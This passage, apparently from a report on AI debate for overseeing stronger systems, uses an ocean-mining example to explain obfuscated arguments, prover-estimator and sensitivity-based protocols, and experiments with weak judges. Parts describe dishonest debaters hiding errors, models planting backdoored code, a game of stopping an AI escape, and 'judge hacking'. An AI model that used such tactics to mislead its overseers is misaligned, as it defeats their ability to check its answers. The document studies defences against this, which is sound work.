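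Some of that disagreement can be split into parts. Suppose the total loss is the sum of the losses in 16 fishing districts. The forecasts are 1,000 apart, so one half of the list must account for at least 500 of the gap. If the official keeps halving the list this way, four comparisons will lead her to a district where the systems differ by at least 62.5, and she can ask what they assume about it. If they differ over the metal content of the minerals there, a laboratory can settle the question. She may not have to go through all 16 districts. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the plan fails only if the loss is above 1,064, so starting from B's forecast of 1,500, she can stop once she has settled 436 of the gap in A's favor.

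Deciding which field studies to trust is also easy to split into smaller questions, for the same reason as in the caffeine example. System A lists the studies it used and says why it left out the others, and B objects to the exclusion that matters most. The official can then ask a few marine biologists whether A was right to leave that study out.

An ocean model usually includes some random weather, which makes it harder to check. A dishonest system could choose the weather so that every single storm is plausible but eighty years of them together are extremely unlikely. The official could check any step and find nothing wrong. Irving and colleagues left this problem open in 2018. The doubly-efficient protocol addresses it by having both systems supply the randomness. Each names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If either number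 is truly random, so is the result, and neither system can control the weather.

The systems can also agree on every part of an estimate and still disagree about the total. Suppose both say that the loss would be 400 without the metal or any further warming, that the metal alone would add 50, and that warming alone would add 50. System A adds these up and gets 500. System B gets 1,500 because it argues that fish weakened by heat can't tolerate the metal, so the two together do far more damage. Comparing the parts one by one won't reveal this disagreement, which is about how they combine. The official now has one claim to investigate instead of two long reports, but she can't check it by running a step of the model, because the systems disagree about which model is right.

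The official could test part of it in tanks. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman studied how to choose the better of two models when finding each true result requires an expensive experiment. In their setting, a judge picks test cases and two competing parties report the true results. If the reports conflict, the judge runs one of the disputed experiments herself and believes the party that reported it correctly. For predictions that are either right or wrong, this lets her choose a model whose error rate is at most slightly above that of the better one. With only one party, she would have to run nearly every possible experiment to do as well. The method assumes that one party is honest and knows the results, and in the general case that party may have to do an impractical amount of computing. The official could use this method to learn which model better predicts how fish in a tank respond to heat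 and metal over a few months, but not whether either model holds for a whole ocean over eighty years.

Both models might also leave something out, such as a plankton species that the young fish eat. Checking a model's steps can't reveal what is missing from it. Even if B names the plankton, judging how much it matters requires another forecast about the distant future, and the systems may disagree about that too.

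A system may also fail to find a mistake when there is clear evidence of one. B could recognize that A's conclusion contradicts everything known about fisheries and still be unable to identify which of several thousand plausible steps is false. Researchers use the term *obfuscated argument* for an argument containing an error that neither the opponent nor the judge can feasibly locate.

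## Handling arguments too large to refute

Researchers learned how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are, arguments whose errors even their authors can't find, by having people play the debaters. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems, judged by people who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters first relied on evasion and ambiguity, for instance by changing what a statement meant halfway through, and the researchers wrote new rules against each trick. To stop the shifting meanings, they let a debater question an opponent's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. None of the rules stopped dishonest debaters from using obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument could be built for every physics question they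 were studying.

### How an error hides

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick test proves that it is the product of smaller numbers, but finding those numbers is vastly harder. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any factors can choose a number X and claim that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but can't tell which. If it always could, it could keep narrowing the range until it found a factor. The search by halves that worked on the ocean model fails here because it needs someone who can tell which half contains the error.

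System A could do the same to the official. Suppose the fisheries will in fact collapse, and A wants to defend the claim that they will survive. It picks a related statement to which both systems give even odds, such as that most of the metal will sink below the depth where young fish feed. It then claims that the metal will sink and that, if it sinks, the fisheries will survive. Together these claims imply a false conclusion, so one must be false, but B doesn't know which. A then splits each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and, in the logician's sense of "if", exactly one is false. B can only reply that each claim has about one chance in 1,024 of being wrong.

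An honest argument can look just like this, because a dishonest B could give the same reply even if all 1,024 claims were true. An official who checked 20 claims at random would find nothing wrong with the honest argument, but she would also find nothing wrong with the dishonest one 98 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano mapped out parts of two honest physics arguments and found that the debaters' largest disagreement about any single point was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent confidence. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99 percent sure of a small claim about physics.

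B can be sure that A's conclusion is wrong and still not find the error, because experts often know things for reasons that don't match any argument a layperson could follow. For example, B might have learned from thousands of past fisheries which ones collapse, while A's argument is about how metal particles sink. B can recognize from this experience that A is wrong, but the experience doesn't help it identify which of A's claims is false.

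B could ask A to show that it can answer the kind of question its argument relies on. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a version in which B creates a similar problem whose answer it already knows. In the RSA example, B could multiply two large primes and ask A whether the product has a factor below some number. If A can't answer, it had no good grounds for its own claims about factors. This approach works for only some kinds of problem.

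The official could also demand that A write out every step in a form people can check, as doubly-efficient debate requires. The resulting argument may be far too long. If a system reaches its answer in a million steps and the version people can check takes that number squared, A would have to write a trillion steps.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough to search for errors, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only when many steps are wrong. They also thought many important decisions have no such argument to support them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI safety institute (UK AISI), still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs to work. The two main attempts at a solution both develop the idea of robustness.

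### Estimating instead of refuting

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the opponent's job. System B no longer has to find the error. It only has to estimate how likely each claim is, and A has to show that an estimate is wrong. The debate runs as follows:

1. A answers the question, and B estimates the probability of each answer. A earns a small reward to the extent that B agrees with it.
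2. A divides its claim into a few sub-claims, and B estimates how likely they are, including how they depend on one another.
3. A says whether B's earlier estimate for the whole claim was too high, too low or about right. The rules compare that estimate with what B's new estimates imply. A gains in proportion to the gap if it named the right direction, and loses as much if it named the wrong one.
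4. A chooses a sub-claim, and the two systems repeat the process on it until they reach one that a person can judge.
5. The person's verdict replaces B's new estimates in the final comparison.

B's reward is always the opposite of A's, and the stakes rise each round, so the comparison with the person's verdict counts most.

A system no longer gains by hiding an error. Suppose system A divides a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither A nor system B knows which. B gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If A picks one and says that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 in the tenth, for an average of zero. Saying that 90 percent is too high also averages zero. A can gain on average only if it knows something about the sub-claims that B doesn't.

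B therefore needs estimates that A can't improve on, and the proof shows that B can produce them with not much more computation than A uses. The procedure in the proof starts from even odds and corrects the estimates wherever A could detect an error, until A can't detect any. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the truth, so the proof establishes only that a suitable strategy of limited size exists. The size also grows very fast with the number of sub-claims in a round. One factor in the bound is 64 for two sub-claims and more than a billion for ten.

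The rules are harder on an honest A. Suppose a conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims, and all ten are true. B can falsely claim that the conclusion has only a 50 percent chance of being true, by saying there is a 50 percent chance that one sub-claim is false and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. B then gives each sub-claim a 95 percent chance of being true, so A can expose an error of only 5 percentage points in any one of them. In the next round, B can spread those 5 points over ten smaller claims.

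For this reason the guarantee for an honest A depends on a condition called *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of up to ε in the probabilities of the individual sub-claims can shift the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. In the example with ten sub-claims, ρ is 10. In a debate d rounds deep, an honest A is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With five rounds, that minimum is 1/64 if ρ is 2 and one in a million if ρ is 10. (The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers later found and fixed the error.) An honest A may lose if its argument is not stable enough, so the protocol can reject a good plan. But A gains nothing by making a false argument unstable, and on average the protocol does not reward A for defending a bad plan.

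The result holds only on average, which is a serious limitation for the official, who is deciding about a single ocean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that when the two systems are trained on many questions, the rewards favor an A that answers nearly all of them correctly. They don't prove that a judge can tell who is right in a particular debate. B's best strategy also depends on A's, so B needs training against the particular opponent it will face. Irving, replying to readers of the paper's announcement, added that the method works only if B has the knowledge that A has. If A is a much stronger or very different model, it may be able to steer the debate in ways B can't defend against.

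Training may not produce the systems the theorem describes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to play both roles on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator didn't reliably improve, the smallest prover barely changed its behavior, and many sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, but their experiments can't show whether the cause was that mismatch or the models' small size. The researchers also didn't get as far as testing hidden errors.

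*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) adds a theoretical concern by showing that a winning honest strategy can exist even though competing debaters can't learn it from the judge's verdicts. In some of these cases, debaters that cooperate can learn it after a fixed number of mistakes. The paper also shows that in some problems where the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts cause on the order of d × k mistakes.

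### Picking one part at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offered a simpler protocol with a guarantee for each individual question. A divides its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Its answers must support the claim under a combining rule agreed beforehand, such as a majority vote. B can then win at once by showing that the claim depends too delicately on its sub-claims. Otherwise, B picks one sub-claim at random, and A has to defend it in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the one small claim that remains.

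Suppose A claims that most of 99 studies found fish unharmed by the metal, and lists 66 that it says did. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 studies found this, so A must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26 percent, of exposing an error. Sixteen random checks raise the chance to at least 99 percent, and B doesn't need to know which studies A got wrong.

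Now suppose A lists only 50. A single false entry is enough to turn a minority into a majority, so a random pick may have only one chance in 50 of finding it, and B would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the protocol, B can object that the claim is too delicate, and A loses even if all 50 entries are correct. The official would learn only that A had failed to make its case, not that the fish are in danger.

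The measure of delicacy is called *fractional block sensitivity*. Imagine a liar who must falsify enough sub-claims to reverse the conclusion, and who picks them at random to keep each one's chance of being false as low as possible. With 66 studies listed, the best method is to falsify 17 chosen at random, which gives each a 17/66 chance of being false. The sensitivity is the reciprocal of that chance, 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 studies listed, falsifying one is enough, so the sensitivity is 50. Fractional block sensitivity equals the smallest ρ for which an argument is stable, so both protocols handle the same class of arguments.

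B can also use the calculation to decide how often to pick each part. Suppose A's conclusion requires both the majority of studies and a laboratory result on the mineral's metal content. If B picked evenly among the 67 items, it would choose the laboratory result only once in 67 tries. If B picks the laboratory result about a fifth of the time, it has at least a one-in-five chance of exposing an error that reverses the conclusion, wherever that error is. The spot checks that Chen and colleagues proposed for a single system are a special case in which every judgment gets equal weight.

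The protocol saves more work as the debate gets deeper. Suppose each claim rests on 99 others, and the debate goes down five levels. The bottom level then contains 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, sub-claims. If the sensitivity is at most 4 at every level, one run of the protocol has at least a 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024, chance of exposing a false conclusion. Near certainty therefore takes about 1,024 repetitions, multiplied by a logarithmic factor that depends on how sure the judge wants to be.

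| Support for each claim | Sensitivity | Repetitions at depth five, before the logarithmic factor |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99, majority needed | at most 4 | 1,024 |
| 50 of 99, majority needed | 50 | about 313 million |
| 99 of 99, all needed | 99 | about 9.5 billion |

In the best case, B needs about 4,700 runs to have a 99 percent chance of catching a false conclusion. Each run that reaches the bottom ends with a person judging one small claim. A team of reviewers could manage that, but the official couldn't do it alone.

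For her, the main improvement over estimating probabilities is that the guarantee covers her particular question. Honesty is also each system's best strategy whatever the other does, so B doesn't need special training against A. But an honest A still has to find an argument with low sensitivity and be able to answer every sub-claim in it.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better on the same argument. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels, any method needs on the order of ρ^d human judgments to decide reliably whether the conclusion holds. For a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, a checker needs at least 1,004 judgments to be right 99 percent of the time, even with an honest assistant and a view of the whole argument. With far fewer judgments, some set of errors would reverse the conclusion and probably go unnoticed.

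The proof assumes that the small claims at the bottom of the argument are all different questions, and that the only way to learn how a person would judge a claim is to ask. Under those assumptions, better debate rules can't help the judge check a delicate argument. Either A has to find a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, or the judge needs a way to infer some human judgments from others. Chen and colleagues found that a checker needs to ask only one question when all the answers follow a sufficiently simple mathematical formula, but nobody has such a formula for human judgment.

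### Whether long forecasts qualify

Many forecasts take the delicate form. B's objection to the ocean plan might be a chain of six links: the minerals release a metal, the metal stays near the surface, plankton absorb it, young fish eat the plankton, fewer fish survive, and the stock never recovers. Every link must hold, so the sensitivity is 6, and checking links at random saves nothing over checking them all. Checking six links is manageable, but an eighty-year forecast that calculates each year from the one before has eighty. Few reviewers could tell a link that is 99 percent certain from one that is certain, yet if each of the eighty holds with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the rest, the whole chain has only a 45 percent chance of holding.

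A's reassurance can be just as fragile. A can refute this chain by naming one broken link, and the official can check just that link. But to show that the fisheries will survive, A must correctly identify a broken link in every chain that could lead to collapse, even if there are forty.

A short chain can still work if each link has broad support. Suppose each of B's six links rests on 66 of 99 studies. That makes 594 sub-claims, but the sensitivities multiply to at most 6 × 4 = 24, so about 110 random picks give a 99 percent chance of exposing a false conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling delicate mathematical sub-claims separately, with proofs that a computer can check. Similarly, the official could search by halves in disputes about running the ocean model and use random picks only for disputes about the evidence.

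Broad support helps only if the pieces of evidence are independent. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) reports that stable arguments exist whenever the basic claims have enough independent evidence, but leaves open whether a human judge can tell that even three pieces of evidence are independent. If all 99 studies used the same faulty method to measure metal, and reviewers also trusted it, every randomly chosen study would pass inspection and the conclusion would still be wrong.

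In reply to that announcement, Barnes said the protocol did not solve the original physics examples. The definition of stability used at the time excluded any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that depends on every step. The corrected definition allows such arguments but requires much more computation for them. Barnes also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in those experiments had used the wrong tactics, and could have built sturdier arguments from independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed that experiments are needed to find out how often a true conclusion has a stable argument.

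Even independent evidence about an effect eighty years away has to come from other times and places. The official might have records from dozens of fisheries exposed to similar metals, most of them supporting the same conclusion. The forecast would still depend on the claim that a warmer ocean late in the century will respond as those waters did. However often B picks that claim, a person has to judge it, and none of the records can show whether it is true.

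## What experiments show about weak judges of stronger systems

Whatever its rules, a debate is decided by a person or a weaker AI model. To test how well such judges do, researchers choose questions whose answers they already know, keep the answers from the judges, and count how often the judges are right after hearing a stronger system argue. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for one answer and nobody opposes it.

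### Early gains from a hidden text

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two early experiments in which people debated and judged questions about long passages of text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024; LLMs are large language models) reports that the judges did not become significantly more accurate after either one or two rounds of argument. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had skilled people debate about a text that the judge could not read. Debate helped this time, but the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges in the consultancy version often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

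More persuasive AI debaters restored the benefit. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of GPT-4 Turbo a science-fiction story that the judge never saw. Over three rounds, each copy argued for a different answer to a question about the story. They could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as genuine only if it matched the text.

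| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also made the systems more persuasive, for example by having them write several drafts and keeping the one that a simulated judge rated highest. This raised the judge's accuracy in debate but lowered it in consultancy, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than at defending right ones.

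These judges mostly lacked information. Once they had the right passages, they could reason about the story as well as anyone, and the program guaranteed that the passages were real. If one debater left out a damaging line, the other had good reason to quote it. Competition between the debaters therefore gave the judge the missing evidence and left her little to work out herself.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see. They used nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science problems, nothing was hidden. Weak AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy throughout. But most judges did clearly better with debate than alone only when the article was hidden, and they did better still when they could read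 it themselves. On the text questions with nothing hidden, judges somewhat weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate, and the weakest judge did better alone.

Consultancy was also easy to beat, because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In those cases, judges believed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, judges caught wrong choices much more often, though they also rejected right ones more often.

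The official lacks both information and understanding. If system A omits a field measurement and system B quotes it, she can confirm the quotation, much as Khan's judges could. But she could read every paper on ocean chemistry and still not know whether fish weakened by heat can tolerate the metal. The hidden-text experiments provide little evidence about judges who lack that kind of understanding.

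### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied weak judges of stronger models directly by letting the judge see the whole problem. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it. A second copy of the model acted as *critic*, a system that assesses another system's answer and reports its flaws, but it was free to agree. A weaker model then ruled the answer correct or incorrect. The consultancy version was the same without the critic, so no model had to defend an answer it had not produced itself.

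The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that require the solver to work out a rule and reproduce a hidden grid exactly. Because some judges tend to accept every answer, the researchers scored them by *macro-F1* instead of accuracy. For correct answers, the F1 score is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of correct answers accepted, b the number of incorrect answers accepted, and c the number of correct answers rejected. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for incorrect answers. If 75 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who accepts all 100 is 75 percent accurate, but her F1 is 0.86 for correct answers and zero for incorrect ones, so her macro-F1 is 0.43.

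| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked for itself, consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | 15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | 14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 | 82% / 31% |
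| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

Debate helped on three pairings, and the last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. The checking rates come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. The larger Qwen pairing's gain depends partly on the wording of the instructions. With a simpler prompt, it was 7.3 points instead of 14.0, because the judge did better under consultancy while its debate score hardly changed.

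On the three successful pairings, the judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. This helps the official more than a drop in wrong rejections would, because wrongly approving the minerals could destroy a fishery, while wrongly rejecting them would leave the carbon problem unchanged.

Checking answers was easier than producing them in all five pairings, so that doesn't explain why debate helped in only three. Models that solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems correctly classified 76 to 91 percent of the answers. The gains instead tracked how much better the critic was than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better, and judges who read its criticism came within about 3 points of its score. In the other two, the critic was no better than the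 judge working alone, so its criticism could add little.

The unsuccessful judges also stopped checking. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a program that worked for every input except zero. The critic pointed this out, but the judge drew up a table of tests that wrongly assumed the program had a special rule for zero, and confidently dismissed the objection.

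In one successful case, the task was to build a tree, a branching network of points, in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total. The proposed program rejected only totals smaller than the number of points, n. The judge accepted the program after going through the sample inputs. The critic then pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so a tree with three points can't have a total of 3. The judge worked out the limit for itself, confirmed that the smallest total for three points is 5, and changed its verdict. It only had to check one claim about a tree with three points, not write a better program.

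One independent critic helped the judge more than extra speeches did, and later rounds of argument added nothing measurable. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and showed the judge only the answer and the critic's opening statement, verdicts on the successful pairings stayed the same in 94 to 99 percent of cases. On the code tasks, adding a second advocate for the answer didn't close the gap with debate.

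This result may not apply to longer disputes. A faulty program often fails on a single input that the critic can name immediately, but protocols that divide an argument into parts need many rounds to reach the disputed step. The ocean forecast might also need many rounds. The study also measured only the verdicts, so rebuttals could still help when debate is used to train systems.

### A test before use

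Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic and a judge before relying on them. The test uses a small set of questions with known answers, of the same kind as the real question, to find out whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

For the first, suppose the official collects 100 past proposals for managing fisheries, of which 60 were sound and 40 flawed. Working alone, she accepts 55 of the sound ones but catches only 12 of the flawed ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.60. System B, as critic, accepts 54 of the sound ones and catches 30 of the flawed ones, for about 0.83. Because B does much better than she does, its criticism could improve her verdicts. If B had also scored 0.60, listening to it would probably have wasted her time, however fluent the criticism.

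For the second, she reads B's criticisms and rules on each proposal again, while a colleague records whether she worked through the disputed point or only repeated what B said. The colleague could also slip in a few criticisms that an expert knows to be false. If she accepts those as readily as the true ones, she is trusting B instead of checking the criticisms, and her score will be good only as long as B is honest.

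The experiment tested only five pairings. In the two that failed, the critic had no advantage and the judge had stopped checking, so the experiment can't show whether either fault alone would have caused failure. All three successes came from the most capable pairings, so general ability may explain part of the difference. It is still worth asking whether the critic has an advantage and whether the judge is checking, because a judge who gets no better information, or doesn't examine it, has no obvious way to improve.

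The official's harder problem is finding suitable questions. B may have read how the past proposals turned out, and its score would then partly reflect memory and not predict how well it does on a new plan. Most of the cases will also concern effects that appeared within a few years, and a critic good at spotting these might be no better than the official at judging what happens in year 80.

### People who start with the wrong belief

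The official may also begin with a mistaken opinion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from people about ten scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone might think that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, and so assume that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific claim in three short turns each, and the participant answered again.

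Accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. In a separate group that heard a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference chance could easily explain. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but it is less impressive because accuracy started below the 50 percent that guessing would give. Participants would also have improved if they had replaced their first answers with coin tosses.

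The researchers also asked people about a different claim on the same topic, to see whether they had corrected the underlying belief. Accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent after. Carro and colleagues say the debate's benefit carries over to related questions, but the result was not statistically significant, and the plausible range for the second figure runs from 49 to 67 percent. If the official learns from a debate that one claim about the metal is false, she may still not understand the metal.

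Confident participants were right more often. Across all participants who judged alone or in groups of people, 61.3 percent were right after the debate. Among the fewer than a third who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75 percent were right. An official who is unsure after a debate has good reason to look for more evidence before deciding.

Groups of judges did better, mainly when their members answered separately:

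| Who decides | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| People in a discussion group | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The researchers produced the votes by recombining judgements they had already collected, so nobody has yet tested voting in a separate trial. Only the gains for single judges and for the two kinds of vote were statistically significant. Discussion after the debate added no reliable improvement. The official could therefore ask several reviewers to read the same debate and record their verdicts and confidence before they confer.

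Replacing the reviewers with AI models gave mixed results. After reading debates, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. When the researchers instructed models to hold a false belief, debate helped some of them correct it but made others wrong more often.

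Panels of AI judges were no more reliable. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference, and requiring copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Discussion improved a panel of seven only when its members were different models with different assigned personas, in which case accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Copies of a single model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

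Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information she lacks. Most of the AI judges had probably been trained on the relevant facts and gave accurate answers before any debate began, while most of the people had not come across those facts. That would make these results similar to those of the hidden-text experiments, except that the participants lacked the information only because they had never read about the subject. No experts verified the statements, and judging them took no long chain of reasoning, so the study doesn't show how people cope with an argument they can barely follow.

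### Letting the two systems settle it

A judge who can't follow the argument might do better if the systems stopped trying to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of AI models. The models answered expert-level questions independently, and the study kept 620 questions on which they disagreed and one of them was right. In the debate version, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, both models aimed to find the truth, and on each turn they named the *crux*, the premise or step that caused the disagreement, then either kept their answer or adopted the other's. A much weaker model read the exchange and gave the final answer.

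| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Always following the stronger model of each pair | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, models and test. After a debate, the judges did about as well as if they had guessed between the two answers. They did better when they read the models' arguments separately, without a debate.

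The judge played a small role in the collaborative version. The models reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5 percent of the time. Most of the judge's mistakes must therefore have come when both models agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". Always backing the stronger model would have worked slightly better, but the judge would have to know which model was stronger.

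The models' reported confidence also gave little warning of their errors. Jiang and colleagues compared the confidence each model reported with whether its choice on that turn was right. The scores suggest that the models mostly reported high confidence whether they were right or wrong. If system A gives way to system B about the metal and says it is now sure, its stated certainty is poor evidence that it was right to give way.

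Collaboration helped stronger judges less. With one of the two pairs of models, the weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher with collaboration than with debate, but the two stronger groups did slightly better with debate. The procedure also assumes that both models are honest. A dishonest system could pretend to be persuaded, or talk an honest one out of a correct answer.

The official could still use the collaborative version to find the crux and then ignore any agreement. She would keep A's and B's original answers on record, ask each to write down what would change its answer, and investigate the disputed point herself. If they then agree, she should ask which piece of evidence led one of them to change its answer, and check that evidence.

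### How success falls as the gap widens

The official would also like to know how much more capable than her a system can be before she can no longer judge it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If the stronger side is rated D points above the weaker side, the weaker side's chance of winning is

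1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

A gap of 400 points means ten-to-one odds against the weaker side, or about a 9 percent chance that it wins. That chance is 24 percent at 200 points and 1 percent at 800.

General ability doesn't translate directly into success at oversight, so the researchers rated the two separately. For general ability, they used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which of two models' answers people prefer. For oversight, they had models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and gave every model one rating for each role.

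| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, find the one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but at 51.7 percent it is barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. Success rates fall further as the gap grows, although the rate for debate levels off at about 50 percent.

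The effect of model ability differed across the four games. In debate, more capable judges chose better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them, perhaps because a stronger model helps the honest side as much as the dishonest one. Backdoor Code was more worrying because attackers improved faster than overseers. However, the stronger attackers mostly produced more faults that worked, and overseers were no more likely to miss these than the working faults of weaker attackers.

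These estimates already include help from intermediate overseers. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then helps to check an even stronger one. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and every point of general ability counts fully in both roles. The overseer then has an even chance against a system 400 points above it. If it instead checks a system 200 points above it, and that system checks the target, each step succeeds 76 percent of the time and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the success rate falls to 52 percent because each extra step is another chance to fail.

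The 400-point figures are extrapolations, because the models in the study had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, a gap of at most 274 points. The researchers ran most of the games in early 2025 and told the models to deceive, which is different from facing a system with its own reasons to deceive. Chatbot Arena ratings depend on whether people like an answer as well as whether it is right. The official has no rating on that scale, so she can't read her own chance of success off the table. She can still conclude that a method that works on systems slightly more capable than the judge may be close to useless on much stronger ones, so she should repeat the test of critic and judge whenever she gets a new system.

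### Questions with known answers

The experimenters could score these judges only because they already knew the answer to every question or could determine the result at the end of the game. That leaves out questions like the official's, where even the experts don't know the answer. Such questions may also be harder to judge, because a question usually gets a known answer only after somebody has found evidence that settles it. A critic in the experiments could point to a failing input or a line in a story, but in the ocean case the decisive observation may not exist until the fish are gone.

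Most of the experiments also gave the judge one right answer and one wrong one, so rejecting either meant accepting the other, but the official may face two bad proposals. The experiment by Elasky and colleagues comes closest to her situation, since its judges ruled on a single answer and could reject it without endorsing another.

These experiments also did not test judges against systems that had learned to exploit them. Kenton and colleagues note that developers had trained their debaters to be honest, which may have made them poor advocates for wrong answers. A system that had learned from thousands of verdicts which arguments people accept could be much harder to judge, even on questions whose answers are easy to look up.

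## Keeping the judge from being persuaded of the wrong answer

When developers train an AI system on a judge's verdicts, they reward it for winning, which favors right answers only to the extent that the judge is reliable. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. A system that answers 60 percent of questions correctly wins 66 percent of the time, and one that is always right wins 90 percent. But if an authoritative phrase makes the judge accept 95 percent of answers, right or wrong, a system that uses it wins more often than one that is always right but doesn't use it.

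*Judge hacking* means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. The system needn't intend to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever behavior came before a win. If a judge always trusts the longer answer, for example, the system learns to write long answers. Random errors, such as those a judge makes when tired, do less harm because they go in both directions and roughly cancel over thousands of verdicts.

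### How far AI systems can move people

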